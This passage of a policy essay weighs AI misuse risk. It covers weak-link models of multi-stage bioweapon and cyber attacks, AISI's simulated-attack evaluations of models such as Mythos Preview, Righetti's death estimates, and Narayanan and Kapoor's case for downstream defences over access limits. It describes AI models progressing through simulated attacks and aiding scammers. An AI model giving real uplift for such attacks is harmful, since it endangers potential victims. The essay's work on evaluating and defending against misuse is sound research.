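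The essay is about human extinction, for which past events are a much weaker guide than they are for epidemics. Its objection is still a reason not to treat Righetti's 1.0% as a measurement. It is a weaker reason not to use the number to set out assumptions, because critics can dispute Righetti's inputs one at a time. Governments also have to decide what to do about the risk, even if they refuse to estimate it.

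### When one missing stage hides progress

Trials can also mislead by showing no effect. If an attack works only when every stage succeeds, AI can get much better at most stages without changing the final result.

Economists use weak-link models, also called O-ring models, for production of this kind. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that these models multiply inputs together to get output, so output collapses if one input is missing. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI and jobs. When the steps of a job depend on one another, the share of steps that AI can do is a poor guide to its effect, since AI may take over a whole chain of steps at once.

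Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has five stages. A beginner has a 1% chance of completing any one stage alone, and a 90% chance if AI is good enough to help with that stage.

| Stages where AI is good enough | Chance of completing all five | Expected successes among 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00008% | 0.00008 |
| 3 | 0.007% | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 59% | 59 |

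With four stages solved, a trial of 100 people would have about an even chance of recording no successes. After one more improvement, no larger than the earlier ones, 59 people would succeed. A trained person who could already do the fifth stage would have a 59% chance of success one improvement sooner, which is another reason to test people with some training as well as novices.

The experts Righetti interviewed mostly rejected the idea that an attack has a single hard step. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Removing one slice raises the risk somewhat, and removing several has a multiplying effect. Righetti estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year if AI can coach people through laboratory work and planning, and 50,000 if it can also help identify a dangerous virus.

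Partial progress gives some warning of later success. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, one model was already averaging 16 steps when the number of completed attacks was still zero. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, tested attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

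Trials should therefore record each stage separately. Researchers should also give some participants the finished result of the stage where most people fail, to see how far they get afterwards. It would be a bad sign if most of them then finished the task. It would also be a bad sign if a model kept getting further as testers gave it more computing power, as Mythos Preview did up to the largest budget AISI tried. A null result for the whole task is much more reassuring if participants still fail at several separate stages.

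### Limiting access before harm appears

Policymakers have to act before all this uncertainty clears, and they disagree about whether to control the models or strengthen everything around them.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, where attackers use its output. A phisher might ask a model to read social media profiles, pick out employees and write a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the request for the email looks the same whether it is for phishing or marketing. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. The essay extends this argument to hacking, where defenders can find and fix flaws, and to biological weapons, where suppliers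 can control materials and screen orders.

Narayanan and Kapoor add in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that limits on access gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium in nuclear controls. They also think restrictions need a stronger justification when nobody has yet shown the harm, since the burden falls on companies and users who have done nothing wrong. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limited access may help in the short run by giving defenders time.

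The essay is a reply to Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what it will be able to do. Thompson is vague about which restrictions should follow. A more specific argument is that some mistakes can't be undone. A government that wrongly delays a model can allow it later, but if it wrongly permits an open-weight release, it can't recall the copies. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call such releases irreversible. An epidemic is irreversible too, so waiting for visible harm makes sense only where harm arrives in small amounts over time.

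On this view, a delay of a few months could be valuable. Righetti estimates 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or 1,000 a month, so a three-month delay that worked perfectly would avoid about 3,000. That figure is at least as uncertain as Righetti's estimates, and it leaves out what patients and researchers would lose by waiting for a useful model.

There is good evidence for downstream defences, at least against fraud. Checks on account names hindered impersonation without any change to language models, while the dating-app company's requests to a model looked harmless. Limiting access to models helped less, because banned users found new accounts and scammers could manage with weaker models. Forum members' complaints suggest that safeguards still hinder scammers somewhat.

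But fraud also shows that downstream defences usually improve after people have lost money. Victims and banks could absorb delays like Australia's in applying its scam-prevention law because each loss was limited and some of the money was recovered. The failure of filters to stop fraud also does not prove that they would fail in biology, where some requests are plainly dangerous.

The case for acting early is therefore strong for engineered viruses and weak for scams. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest preferring policies that remain useful even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is useful under either side's assumptions. Righetti reports that government guidelines on screening are not legally binding and that companies apply them unevenly, so for now the downstream defences in biology are only partly in place.

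### A checklist, tried on one argument

The 2025 Knight essay is a clear example of arguing from fraud to other kinds of misuse. After describing the defences against phishing, it states that "similar patterns hold in other domains" and turns to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The table applies eight questions to that inference. The same questions would apply equally well to an argument that fraud proves AI to be dangerous.

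| Question | Answer for the argument from phishing |
|---|---|
| What does it claim about the other domain? | The best defences lie downstream of the model. The claim concerns where to defend, and gives no size or date for the risk. |
| What is the evidence from fraud? | Mostly reasoning about how phishing works. Later evidence on bank checks and innocent-looking requests supports it. |
| What explains the result in fraud? | Each request looks harmless, and a message must get past filters, the victim and often a bank before money moves. |
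| Does that explanation apply in the other domain? | Largely for ordinary hacking, which often begins with phishing. Only partly for biology, where some requests are recognisable and no bank stands in the way. |
| What do other reference classes suggest? | They disagree. Restrictions on encryption failed, while controls on uranium were costly but partly enforceable. |
| Could a missing stage be hiding progress? | Possibly. The biology argument depends on the later, practical stages staying difficult. |
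| What happens if the argument is wrong? | With phishing, people lose money and defenders adapt. With an epidemic, the first failure could kill millions. |
| What would show that it is wrong? | For hacking, a shift in the balance towards attackers. The passage on biology offers no comparable test. |

The argument holds up well for hacking for profit, although this autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks should make its supporters check the balance again. A reader might reasonably put the relevance of phishing to that crime well above 50%. For engineered epidemics, 10% seems more defensible, and at that level the fraud record moves even odds only to 52 to 48. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about biology, but their case would have to rest on evidence from biology, such as tests of how often suppliers stop a dangerous order.
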